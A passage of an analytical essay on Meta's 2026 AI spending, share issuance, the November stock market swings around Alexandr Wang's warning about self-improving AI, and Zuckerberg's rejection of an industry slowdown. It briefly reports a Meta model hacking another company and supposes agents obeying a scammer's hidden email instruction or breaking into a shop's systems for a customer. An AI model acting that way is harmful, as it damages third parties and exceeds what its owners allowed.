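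Profit also understates what Meta is spending, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use. In the second quarter, Meta spent $31.08 billion on capital projects but recorded only $6.36 billion in depreciation (Meta, 2026). Most of its 2026 capital spending will reduce profits in later years. Cash flow shows the strain better because it counts the money when Meta pays it.

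| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue growth on a year earlier | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second | 28% | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third | 26% | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. It fell during the year because Meta spent more on data centers, chips and other equipment, while cash from operations barely changed.

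The fourth quarter should be worse. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the full year, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months. If operations again produced about $32 billion, Meta would be short by $17 billion to $27 billion. Even so, its existing business would have paid for roughly nine tenths of the year's capital spending.

Meta could afford such a shortfall. At the end of June it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities, slightly more than its long-term debt of $83.7 billion. But it had borrowed $24.9 billion of that debt in the second quarter. It had also stopped buying back its shares, on which it had spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025.

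### Committing more than $100 billion

On the October podcast with John Collison, Zuckerberg and Wang described the decision to spend this much. Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was excited about its progress but that "we haven't seen the models yet", according to the transcript from Cheeky Pint. He said he was about to write a check for "like $100 billion, $200 billion" and asked Wang if he was sure it would work.

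Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, had the same worry. According to Wang, she took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to tell him that the model had to be good. She said Meta would be fine if it was, but if it failed, the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (quoted in Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

Wang was recalling a private conversation from almost a year earlier, and he told the story on the day Meta launched Muse Wonder, when the gamble seemed to have succeeded. Li may have put it less dramatically than he did. But an executive has little reason to invent a colleague's doubts about his own project, and Meta's accounts support her concern, since the company committed most of a year's cash before it had a model to sell.

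The decision was also less sudden than it sounded on the podcast. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an analysis of third-quarter 2025 results, already assumed that Meta planned capital expenditure of more than $100 billion in 2026, so Zuckerberg was choosing how far to exceed that amount.

In its first official figure for the year, given in January 2026, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. It attributed the increase to investment in "our Meta Superintelligence Labs efforts and core business", but did not say how much would go to each. Meta raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion in April, then raised the bottom of the range to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. The midpoint rose from $125 billion to $140 billion in nine months, and most of that increase came before Meta released either the Muse assistant or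 Muse Wonder.

Meta gave no spending figure for 2027 in October and said it was still working on its budget and capacity plans. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, cited forecasts that the technology industry's infrastructure spending would rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). If Meta kept its present share of that total, it would spend about $213 billion in 2027.

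Meta has few other budgets it can cut to pay for AI. It plans to move money out of Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and smart glasses. But it expects the division's losses to shrink only from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The saving would pay for about ten days of capital spending at the 2026 rate. Hours before Meta released its October results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

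### Raising money from shareholders

In May, Meta's managers showed the board three financial scenarios. In all three, Meta would need hundreds of billions of dollars in new money over the next several years and might have to start raising it in fall 2026. Meta disclosed this in a filing on 21 October, summarized in *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026). The filing did not commit Meta to raising the money. Five days later, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the company planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for AI, the largest share sale in its history. That would cover about eight months of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

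The filing also created nonvoting shares, called Class C. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) says that from 19 January 2027, Meta will give shareholders one Class C share for every share they own. This raises no money, but it creates a publicly traded stock that Meta can later sell to investors, give to employees or use to buy companies. Zuckerberg's holding companies approved the change by themselves, with 56.1 percent of the votes.

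Meta can sell Class C shares without weakening Zuckerberg's control. He has 60.6 percent of the vote (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). But even by selling ordinary shares, Meta could have raised about $700 billion before he lost his majority, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. If California introduces a wealth tax, he could also sell Class C shares to pay it without losing any votes. The existence of Class C is therefore weaker evidence that Meta needs money for AI than the scenarios that the board saw in May.

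Under these plans, Meta needs investors to buy new stock, which Zuckerberg cannot force them to do. Existing shareholders cannot outvote him, so he could largely ignore their doubts about AI while advertising paid for everything. If Meta's share price fell 10 percent, the company would have to sell 11 percent more shares to raise the same $95 billion, leaving every existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company. Meta therefore had a direct financial interest in investors' expectations about AI when Wang published his essay. That interest had been much weaker a year earlier, when the company took in more cash than it spent.

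### What AI adds to advertising

AI raises advertising revenue in two ways. Better recommendations keep people on Facebook and Instagram for longer, so Meta can show them more advertisements. Better targeting makes each advertisement more likely to lead to a sale, so advertisers will pay more for it. In the third quarter, the number of advertisements shown rose 10 percent and the average price rose 14 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Together, these amount to an increase of about 25 percent, nearly all of the growth in advertising revenue. Meta's daily users grew only 3 percent, so the growth came mainly from showing each person more advertisements at higher prices.

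Meta's advertising revenue is large enough to support a lot of AI spending. If Meta's capital expenditure for 2026 comes to $140 billion and the equipment lasts 5.5 years, the accounting life Meta adopted for many of its servers in January 2025, the cost is about $25 billion a year. Meta is on course for roughly $250 billion in advertising revenue in 2026, so AI would have to raise that revenue by a lasting 10 percent to cover the cost. Advertising revenue in the third quarter was $13 billion higher than a year before, or $52 billion at an annual rate, so AI would need to account for about half of one year's growth.

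That is possible, but nobody outside Meta can check it, because revenue also grows when the economy does or when Meta puts more advertisements in a feed. The timing gives some reason for doubt, since Meta's revenue also grew 26 percent in the third quarter of 2025, before it nearly doubled its capital spending, and growth slowed during 2026 as the spending rose. However, a larger company has more difficulty keeping up the same growth rate, and data centers still under construction cannot have improved any advertisements yet. The 2026 results therefore show the return on earlier and much smaller investments, and returns usually shrink as a company makes the easiest improvements first.

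It is also unclear how much advertising needs the kind of AI that Wang's division builds. A system that chooses which video to show next does not have to prove theorems or write software. Meta's advertising business grew rapidly even though Llama 4 was a disappointment in April 2025. The two kinds of AI have begun to overlap, though. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) describes tests in which Muse models lowered the cost of processing content. The tests were run outside the live service, so they show only a possible saving.

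### What the new products earn

Meta's new AI products could earn money from subscriptions, fees from developers and businesses, shopping, and devices such as smart glasses and the Muse Charm. The Muse assistant has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026).

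On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg told investors that about a quarter of the assistant's users came back every day, according to 凤凰网's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that shopping was the most common use and that more than a quarter of users had bought something through the assistant, with an average purchase of over $200.

These are good figures for a product six weeks old, but they measure activity rather than income, and Zuckerberg's totals included people on the free version. If 5 percent of 10 million users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $120 million a year. If all of them paid, they would bring in $2.4 billion, less than 1 percent of Meta's yearly revenue.

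Shopping changes this only slightly at its present scale. If 2.5 million people each spent $200 over six weeks, they spent $500 million in total. A 5 percent commission, assumed here for illustration, would have earned Meta $25 million, or a little over $200 million a year at that rate. This income could grow quickly, since the payment company PayPal and the online-store company Shopify have both opened their checkouts to the assistant.

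Meta has tried to persuade people that a subscription pays for itself. In September Wang challenged users on X to have the assistant make or save them $1,000. One startup founder said it had found him car insurance that was $3,500 a year cheaper. One year of that saving would cover the $20-a-month subscription for more than 14 years. But *Meta’s AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that many of the replies came from Meta's own employees and that nobody had independently checked the savings.

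Zuckerberg expected Meta to make the assistant ten times as efficient in its use of computing power within a year. If efficiency kept improving quickly after that, he told investors, the assistant would become highly profitable within the next few years. He did not say it was profitable yet. The forecast is plausible, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast across the industry. But competitors may use their own savings to cut prices. Users may also ask for longer and harder tasks as soon as these become affordable, which would use up part of the gain.

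Meta's AI sales to businesses are at an earlier stage. It charges developers for access to its models and to Muse Code, its coding agent. It plans to offer agents to small businesses first, and later a version of the Muse assistant that larger companies can build into their own systems. Li argued that the market was still open because some of its leading companies had not existed a few years earlier. She expected the business to take several years to develop and said Meta would invest more as customers proved there was demand. This caution is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with Meta's capital budget, which the company increased well before it had that proof.

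### How many subscribers would pay for the data centers

At $20 a month, or $240 a year, Meta would need about 106 million paying subscribers to cover the $25 billion annual cost of its 2026 data centers and equipment from subscriptions alone. That is more than ten times the number of people who had created an account by October.

The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts, what it costs to serve each subscriber, and whether Meta repeats the spending every year, so the table below varies all three. The cost of $15 a month per subscriber is an invented figure, chosen to show how much running costs matter.

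| Assumption | Annual cost to cover | Subscribers needed at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment lasts 5.5 years, no running costs | $25 billion | 106 million |
| Equipment lasts 4 years, no running costs | $35 billion | 146 million |
| 5.5 years, and each subscriber costs $15 a month to serve | $25 billion | 424 million |
| The same, after a tenfold fall in the cost of serving them | $25 billion | 115 million |
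| Meta spends $140 billion every year, no running costs | $140 billion | 583 million |

Running costs explain why Zuckerberg stressed efficiency. If computing power cost $15 a month per subscriber, it would take up three quarters of each fee, and Meta would need four times as many subscribers as it would with no running costs. A tenfold improvement in efficiency would remove almost all of that increase.

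The last row is the most demanding and probably the closest to Meta's actual position. One year of heavy spending adds $25 billion to annual costs, but Meta is planning for more than one year. If it spent $140 billion every year, then after five and a half years $140 billion of its equipment would wear out annually. Covering that from advertising alone would take more than half of the ad revenue Meta expects in 2026.

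The calculation is harsh, however, because it sets one product's revenue against all of the spending. The same data centers also serve advertising, and Meta hopes to sell computing power, models and agents to businesses. Some people will choose the $100 subscription, and if every subscriber did, 21 million would be enough. Meta also has 3.64 billion daily users to sell to, and 106 million subscribers would be only 3 percent of them. But many of those users live in countries where $20 a month is a large sum, and Meta's early success was in the United States and Canada.

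### How far the spending depends on superintelligence

None of these calculations depends on superintelligence in the sense Wang used. Selling subscriptions to 106 million people would take a very useful assistant, but not a superhuman one. In its quarterly results, Meta presents the assistant as progress toward "personal superintelligence", but investors are currently paying for a consumer product and an improving advertising business.

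On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg argued for building computing capacity early so that Meta would be ready if superintelligence came soon (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). If it came later, he said, Meta would use the extra capacity in its core business, which could profitably use more than it had. In the worst case, Meta would build new data centers more slowly until it needed all the capacity it already had.

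This fallback makes the bet less risky than the headline sums suggest, but Meta would not get all its money back. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a company that takes three years to make full use of its data centers will have lost much of the chips' useful life. The fallback is also hard to reconcile with the warning from Li, Meta's chief financial officer. If advertising could profitably use all the computing power, a weak model from Wang's division would have been a disappointment but not a financial disaster. Li may also have been thinking of the share price, since investors can punish a company for wasting money even if it can afford the loss. In either case, Li apparently did not think advertising alone justified spending on this scale.

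Advertising seems able to pay for Meta's 2026 AI spending, but it doesn't seem to explain it. Meta's existing business produced most of the cash, and a lasting 10 percent gain in advertising revenue would cover the cost. Yet Meta could have pursued better advertising with a smaller budget and without a laboratory competing to build frontier models. To earn a return on the hundreds of billions of dollars it may have to raise next, Meta needs AI to become a far larger business than it was in October 2026. Superintelligence could make that happen, as could hundreds of millions of paying customers for ordinary assistants.

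The timing of Wang's essay therefore makes the investor reading plausible. He published it four weeks after the report of the planned $95 billion share sale and two months before the first Class C shares were due. But investors had been responding to a new product and financial results, which were more concrete than superintelligence. Meta's stock had its best month since 2022 in September, when the Muse assistant came out, and the shares rose as much as 7 percent after the October results, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Wang could have cited user numbers and revenue growth to support the share sale, but his essay mentions neither.

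## The stock market fall in the week of the warning

Wang published his essay on a Sunday, two days after technology stocks finished one of their worst weeks since 2020, and some headlines linked the two. The essay can't have caused the fall, which had already happened. There is also no good evidence that it caused Monday's rebound, or that Wang timed it for investors. But Meta's share price had been falling since late September, which shows how quickly investors could turn against a company that was spending heavily on AI.

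### From Anthropic's listing to Huang's return

The "Nasdaq" in the headlines was the Nasdaq Composite, an index that covers nearly all the stocks on the Nasdaq exchange and gives larger companies more weight. The Nasdaq-100 covers only 100 of the largest companies. Technology companies dominate the Composite, so it moves more on AI news than the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies from all industries.

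The Composite had set a record on 6 October and was falling well before the week of the warning. On 5 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, it lost 5.5 percent and closed nearly 12 percent below the record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). A week later Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. He had acknowledged an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, according to Condon's *Nvidia's comeback bet* (2026). The Composite lost only 0.9 percent the next day, Friday 13 November, but ended the week higher, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*.

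The table shows the Composite from that Friday onward. Its figures are taken or derived from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) and *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026), NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), and ABC News' daily summaries for 19 November and 25 November.

| Day in November 2026 | Event | Composite at close | Change | Change since end of 2025 |
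|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 13 | Day after Huang's resignation | 25,136 | −0.9% | +8.2% |
| Wednesday 18 | Nvidia has refused Huang's offer to return | 24,430 | −2.8% in three days | +5.1% |
| Thursday 19 | Anthropic's shares start trading | 23,879 | −2.3% | +2.7% |
| Friday 20 | Alpöge announces the Riemann proof | 22,618 | −5.3% | −2.7% |
| Sunday 22 | Wang publishes his essay | Markets closed | | |
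| Monday 23 | Nvidia reinstates Huang | 24,090 | +6.5% | +3.6% |
| Tuesday 24 | AI stocks fall again | 23,734 | −1.5% | +2.1% |
| Wednesday 25 | Amodei answers the criticism about handover | 23,586 | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The Composite lost 10 percent in the week ending 20 November, and nearly three quarters of the loss came on Thursday and Friday. Anthropic had sold shares at $83 each in the largest public offering ever. They reached $115.10 on Thursday, their first day of trading, but closed at $88.30 on Friday.

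On Monday Nvidia's board reversed itself and reinstated Huang. President Trump had called for this as recently as Sunday night (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent that day, and the Composite recovered 58 percent of the previous week's loss. The Composite lost part of that gain on Tuesday and Wednesday. Markets were closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving. Stocks jumped again on Friday 27 November, completing the American market's strongest week in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*).

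By Monday's close the Composite was again above its level at the end of 2025, so headlines about the lost gain for 2026 were soon out of date. Fortune originally ran Lichtenberg's article under a headline that placed Wang's warning in "the same week the Nasdaq wiped out its entire 2026 gain". It then changed the headline to one about an AI bubble that "refuses to pop". Fortune paired the same essay first with a fall and then with a rebound, which suggests that neither market move had much to do with the essay.

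### Why AI stocks fell and recovered

Analysts gave several reasons for the fall, all of which predate the essay. One was doubt that AI would ever earn enough to justify its cost. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, said on 20 November that investors were losing faith that AI companies could keep spending "unlimited amounts of money" while holding up share prices. The Associated Press explained in *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) that high interest rates made this doubt worse by raising the cost of borrowing to build data centers.

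Another reason was political. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist quoted in Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), expected the lasting result of the midterms to be slower data center construction, especially because Democrats had won many governorships. Some of the winning candidates had campaigned for a slowdown.

Huang's resignation was also a problem for the companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Many of them, including Anthropic, don't make a profit. Nvidia has helped them pay by agreeing to buy computing capacity and other services from them, an arrangement known as circular financing. If Nvidia stopped, these customers would have less money for chips and its sales would fall. Condon quotes Kathleen Brooks, an analyst at the broker XTB, who took Huang's return to mean "more of the same" and added that the market loved it.

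His resignation probably contributed less to the fall than his return did to the rebound. On 20 November Nvidia fell 13.8 percent, its competitor Advanced Micro Devices 13.3 percent, and the memory maker Micron 13.9 percent. Trouble confined to Nvidia should have helped a competitor, so investors were apparently selling the whole industry. On Monday, however, Nvidia rose 31.5 percent while the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent. If Nvidia made up roughly 6 percent of the index, an assumed figure, its gain supplied 1.9 points of that rise.

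The fall also helped bring Huang back. When CNBC asked Trump whether the market had influenced his thinking, he answered "probably so". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, thought Trump had intervened because the market had dropped so much.

### Whether the essay moved prices

Monday was investors' first chance to trade American stocks in response to the essay. *Stock futures rebound as battered AI, chip stocks rally after sell-off* (Betz, 2026) reports that futures, which allow bets on an index before the market opens, were already rising that morning. But over the same weekend experts had confirmed the Riemann proof and Trump had called for Huang's reinstatement, so nobody can separate the effects of the three pieces of news using one day's prices.

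The reporting points clearly to Huang, though. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) credits his reinstatement with halting the slide, and Condon's long account of the rebound never mentions Wang. Technology stocks, which should respond most to news about a chipmaker, also gained the most in the S&P 500, rising 9.0 percent, while communication services, the sector that includes Meta, rose 5.2 percent.

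The essay could have contributed to Tuesday's decline instead. By then members of Congress had responded to it by calling for a ban or for limits on self-improving AI, and investors were already afraid of regulation. AI stocks fell that day although much of the rest of the market rose, as Choe (2026) reported in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*. But a simpler explanation is that investors bought too eagerly on Monday and some then changed their minds. ABC News described Monday as a "relief rally" over Huang and the next two days as a retreat from it.

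Explanations based only on timing are often poor. Ryder (2026), in *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Down 4% on Insider Selling*, attributed a fall in Meta's stock on 5 November to insider selling. The Composite fell 5.5 percent that day, so Meta's shares would probably have dropped even if no insider had sold.

### Whether Wang timed it for investors

A skeptic could argue that the fall prompted the essay, rather than the reverse. Meta was reportedly planning a very large share sale, and a Sunday evening after a terrible week is a good time to try to change investors' minds.

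However, the proof explains the date of Wang's warning at least as well. Alpöge announced the proof on Friday, the Lean communities confirmed it on Saturday, and Wang wrote about it on Sunday. He would have had the same reason to write that weekend if stocks had risen all week. If he wanted to reassure Meta's shareholders, he could have written at any time in the previous month, when they were already selling.

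The essay was also poorly suited to the task. Investors doubted that AI would make enough money and feared that politicians would restrict data centers, but they had less reason to doubt AI's abilities. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1 percent on the day its mathematician announced the proof, although he may have done so too late to affect trading. Wang wrote mainly about what AI can do rather than what Meta would earn from it, and he gave politicians a new reason to intervene.

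But caution does not always deter investors. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Other AI stocks also rose, so the delay may have had little to do with the gain, but it evidently did not deter buyers. A company's share price can therefore rise even when it warns about AI, which weakens the case that Wang must have been acting against Meta's interest. This does not show that he was thinking about the share price when he wrote.

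### Meta's shares

Meta's shares peaked at $777.59 on 24 September, nearly two weeks before the Composite's record. They rose immediately after the October results, but the next day, 22 October, they were down 6.2 percent at $654.33, according to FinancialContent's *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026). A German market report, *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), blamed a "Meta shock" for the Nasdaq-100's 2.9 percent fall that day, as investors asked when the industry's enormous spending would pay off.

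By 27 October Meta's shares had fallen almost 19 percent from their peak, to roughly $630, and were below their price at the start of the year. The Bull's *Meta Platforms Shares Fall Negative On Year* (2026) linked the fall to concern that Meta's AI spending was outpacing its returns. The shares had lost their gain for 2026 more than three weeks before the Composite did.

In early November Meta held up better than many AI stocks. During trading on 5 November it was down about 4 percent, while the Composite ended the day 5.5 percent lower and Nvidia 9 percent lower. On 9 November Meta rose 5.1 percent to about $641, according to Lincoln's *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Up 5.1%* (2026). On 13 November, when the Composite fell, Meta gained another 2.95 percent, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Meta Platforms (A) steigt bei auffällig hohem Handelsumsatz* (2026).

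One likely reason is that Meta buys AI chips and does not depend on selling them. If companies build fewer data centers, Nvidia loses revenue, but Meta could save money and still have its advertising business. Its shareholders might even welcome a slowdown if it applied to competitors too. This makes it harder to know what kind of essay would have pleased them.

Meta did not escape the worst of the selling. On 20 November its shares fell to a new low for the month, according to *Meta Platforms Aktie* (2026), another German report. They must therefore have dropped below about $610, where they had closed on 6 November. The comparison with the indexes on that day is unflattering:

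| On 20 November | Below its autumn high | Change since end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | at least 21% | down at least 3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | more than 10% | −2.7% |
| S&P 500 | about 12% | +0.9% |

Meta's stock fell that far even though its revenue was still growing fast. The legal settlement had hurt its profits, but the larger change was that investors had become less willing to wait for a return on its AI spending. Meta wanted to sell stock, and to raise $95 billion at $610 a share, it would have to issue 27 percent more shares than at its September high.

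## Whether Meta's conduct matches the warning

Wang defended Meta by saying that it had delayed Muse for months and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to serve people instead of self-improving AI. Both claims are partly right. The delayed product was a consumer assistant, and Meta kept releasing stronger models in the meantime. Zuckerberg did make a commitment about computing power, but he gave no figure. Wang also asked the whole industry to change course, but Zuckerberg had rejected the main proposal for doing so collectively two months before the essay.

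### The delay of the Muse assistant

The claim about the delay comes from a post on X by Zuckerberg (2026) on 15 September, days after Meta released the assistant. He wrote that Meta had held Muse back for several months "to focus on safety and security". ABC News makes clear that he meant the personal agent, so accounts of Wang's follow-up post that mention delayed Muse models have the wrong product.

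The difference matters because Meta launched Muse Spark in April and released three better versions of it by early September. The delay kept a product from the public, but there is no sign that it slowed the research that worried Wang. Nor is the delay evidence that Meta was holding back a finished model much better than its public ones.

Wang described the same period differently in his October interview with David Senra, in terms that sound like ordinary product development. According to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), his team built a prototype within two weeks in February, then spent seven months fixing unreliable models and a poor user experience. The team listed more than 100 things the assistant should be able to do, and tested and trained it on each one.

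Both accounts can be true. Only about seven months passed between the prototype and the launch. If "several months" means at least three, Meta had once hoped to launch by about June, when the prototype was roughly four months old. Safety work and quality work must have overlapped.

They are also hard to separate in an agent that reads its owner's mail and spends money. Obeying a scammer's instruction hidden in an email is a security failure, and misreading an invoice and paying it twice is a quality failure, but the owner loses money either way, and better training could prevent both. Wang and Friedman had seen how much people might entrust to such an agent. Friedman told his OpenClaw agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it watched him through a camera and praised him when he did. Wang recalled that Friedman was both excited and scared.

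Safety was probably a real reason for the delay, along with quality. Meta also had a new reason for caution in the final weeks. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg published his August essay days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. The delay lasted several months, so it must have begun before the hack, but the hack would have made it harder to justify rushing.

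The delay seems to have cost Meta little. If 500,000 people had each paid $20 a month for three more months, Meta would have earned $30 million, about what it spends on capital projects in two hours. The greater risk was that a rival would launch first, which Meta could not rule out in the spring. OpenAI ended up unveiling Dots only after the Muse assistant had become a success.

Meta will hold back a consumer product when an early release might harm customers and ruin the product's reputation. That is to its credit, but any sensible company would do the same. Wang worried about AI that improves itself inside a laboratory, where there are no customers to lose and competitors give the company a strong reason to hurry.

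### A commitment without a number

The commitment on computing power comes from the same September post. Zuckerberg called devoting "the significant majority of compute" to serving people one of the best ways to develop AI safely. "Meta has made this commitment and other labs can do this as well," he added. By November, Wang, quoted by Giella, put the share at "the vast majority of compute". That phrase implies a larger share, since few people would call 60 percent a vast majority, though it might pass for a significant one.

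The September wording was also weaker than Zuckerberg's in August. According to *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026), the August essay said that the significant majority of *intelligence* was to go toward people's goals. Meta could keep its September commitment even if a very efficient self-improving system held most of the intelligence, as long as that system used only a small share of the computing power.

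Neither version gives a percentage, a deadline or a way for outsiders to check. Even a fixed share would not cap the amount Meta could devote to self-improvement. Meta's capital spending nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, so that amount nearly doubled too.

It is also unclear what counts as serving people. Running the assistant for a customer plainly counts, unlike letting an AI search for better training methods. But Meta also has to train the next model its customers will use, which takes a great deal of computing power and might or might not count. If Meta counts training as service, it could let AI systems direct much of that training and still say it serves people.

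Serving customers can help improve the models. Axios noted in August that Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction people have with the service, although Meta had recently added an incognito mode.

A consumer business would probably divide its computing power this way without any commitment. Meta has billions of daily users, and it needs computing power to fill their feeds, choose their advertisements and run their assistants. The commitment would matter if self-improvement became a more profitable use of Meta's chips than serving customers. Meta would then be under the most pressure to reinterpret the commitment, and could do so easily because it doesn't include a number.

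Zuckerberg expects that pressure, since he thinks any competitive laboratory must put substantial computing power into self-improvement. Heath calls Zuckerberg's proposal "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it". Heath also says he had not heard another chief executive of a leading AI company discuss self-improvement as a question of where to put capital. Zuckerberg deserves some credit for that, because an auditor could measure how a company divides its computing power. Companies that run large data centers already have to track which jobs use which chips. Meta could define self-improvement, set an absolute ceiling on the computing power used for it, and let an outsider read the records.

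Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI suggested that the measure could help people follow progress and pace it. Outsiders can use the figures to judge whether progress is speeding up, though publishing them doesn't limit OpenAI any more than Zuckerberg's statement limits Meta.

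### Zuckerberg's case against pacing

Zuckerberg wrote his September post in response to a three-step safety plan that Amodei had proposed days earlier. Under the plan, companies and countries would coordinate a slowdown so that safety work could keep up with the models' abilities. According to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), Amodei also wanted shared standards, independent evaluators and a narrow government waiver to let companies cooperate on specified safety issues without breaking competition law. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the idea of pacing AI development. Altman stressed that he meant slower progress than would otherwise occur, not a halt.

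Zuckerberg answered that each laboratory has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and can act without waiting for others. His position was closer to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). Huang still thought a company should pause if its own operations were getting out of control. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg likewise accepted that a company might pause over safety concerns. He objected to a joint pause, and he rejected pacing again in his October interview with the Financial Times.

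Wang argued that customers will not use agents that are misaligned with them, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". This is partly true, since an assistant that ignores its owner is a bad product. But customers can reward only the behavior they see, and they don't see how an unreleased system behaves while doing research in a data center. They also may not mind harm to other people. For example, a customer might be happy with an agent that got them a lower price by breaking into a shop's ordering system.

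He also argued that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Meta's history suggests that liability works slowly. The settlement over teenagers' mental health came after years of complaints about its apps, and the judge in New Mexico imposed the Cambridge Analytica penalty eight years after that scandal became public. The prospect of paying such large sums may have changed some decisions. But Wang thought the coming year would be critical, and eight years would be far too long to wait for a penalty.

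Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $1.5 trillion that causes $15 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so its owners have too little financial reason to prevent the rest. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might be no courts to enforce liability.

Zuckerberg's claim that a laboratory can slow down alone has better support. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for an agreement, and investors did not obviously punish it. Zuckerberg had written about Meta's own delay, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," and he could fairly point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, two months after their leaders had called for pacing.

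But six weeks is a short delay, and the claim conflicts with what Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August essay, that a laboratory that neglects self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". If that is true, a laboratory that slows down alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage. It has a good reason to slow down only if its competitors do too, which is the usual argument for coordinating. I don't see how Zuckerberg can hold both that laboratories must keep racing on self-improvement and that each is free to choose a safe pace, at least for the research Wang warned about.

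### What one refusal does to a slowdown

Forlini argued that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, and quoted an X user who wrote, "One defection breaks the entire strategy". If every company but Meta agreed to slow down, Meta would go on improving its models, and the others would have to speed up again or let Meta overtake them.

This is too strong for a company that is behind. Meta trailed the leader by two and a half to six months when Wang wrote his warning. If the leader slowed to half its old pace and Meta advanced at the leader's old pace, Meta would catch up by half a month every month, so a six-month lag would take a year to close. The table gives other cases.

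| The leader's new pace | Meta catches up if it starts 2.5 months behind | Meta catches up if it starts 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the old pace | after 10 months | after 24 months |
| Half the old pace | after 5 months | after 12 months |
| Complete stop | after 2.5 months | after 6 months |

A slowdown without Meta could therefore last for months before the leader lost its position. That may be enough time to fix a specific security problem, but probably not to learn how to control a superintelligence. The table also assumes that Meta would not slow down when the leader did. A follower learns from the leader's published research and sometimes trains its models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. Heath reports that Zuckerberg added a defense of distillation to the August essay at a late stage. If the leaders stopped improving, a company that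 relied on distillation would have less to learn from and would take longer to catch up.

Zuckerberg's refusal made a slowdown harder to arrange, but it is unfair to treat him as the only obstacle, because Meta's agreement alone would not have been enough. Some people Forlini cites think a slowdown could work only if all companies in the United States and China joined. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored at most four points below Muse Wonder Full in October, so a Chinese company was almost as close to the leader as Meta was.

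Still, a refusal can do damage before anyone catches up. Executives who want to slow down will find it harder to persuade their investors and staff while a rival with over $100 billion a year to spend says openly that it will not join. Meta was also missing from cooperation that had already begun. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Business Times. He didn't think they needed an antitrust waiver, which weakens antitrust risk as an excuse for staying out.

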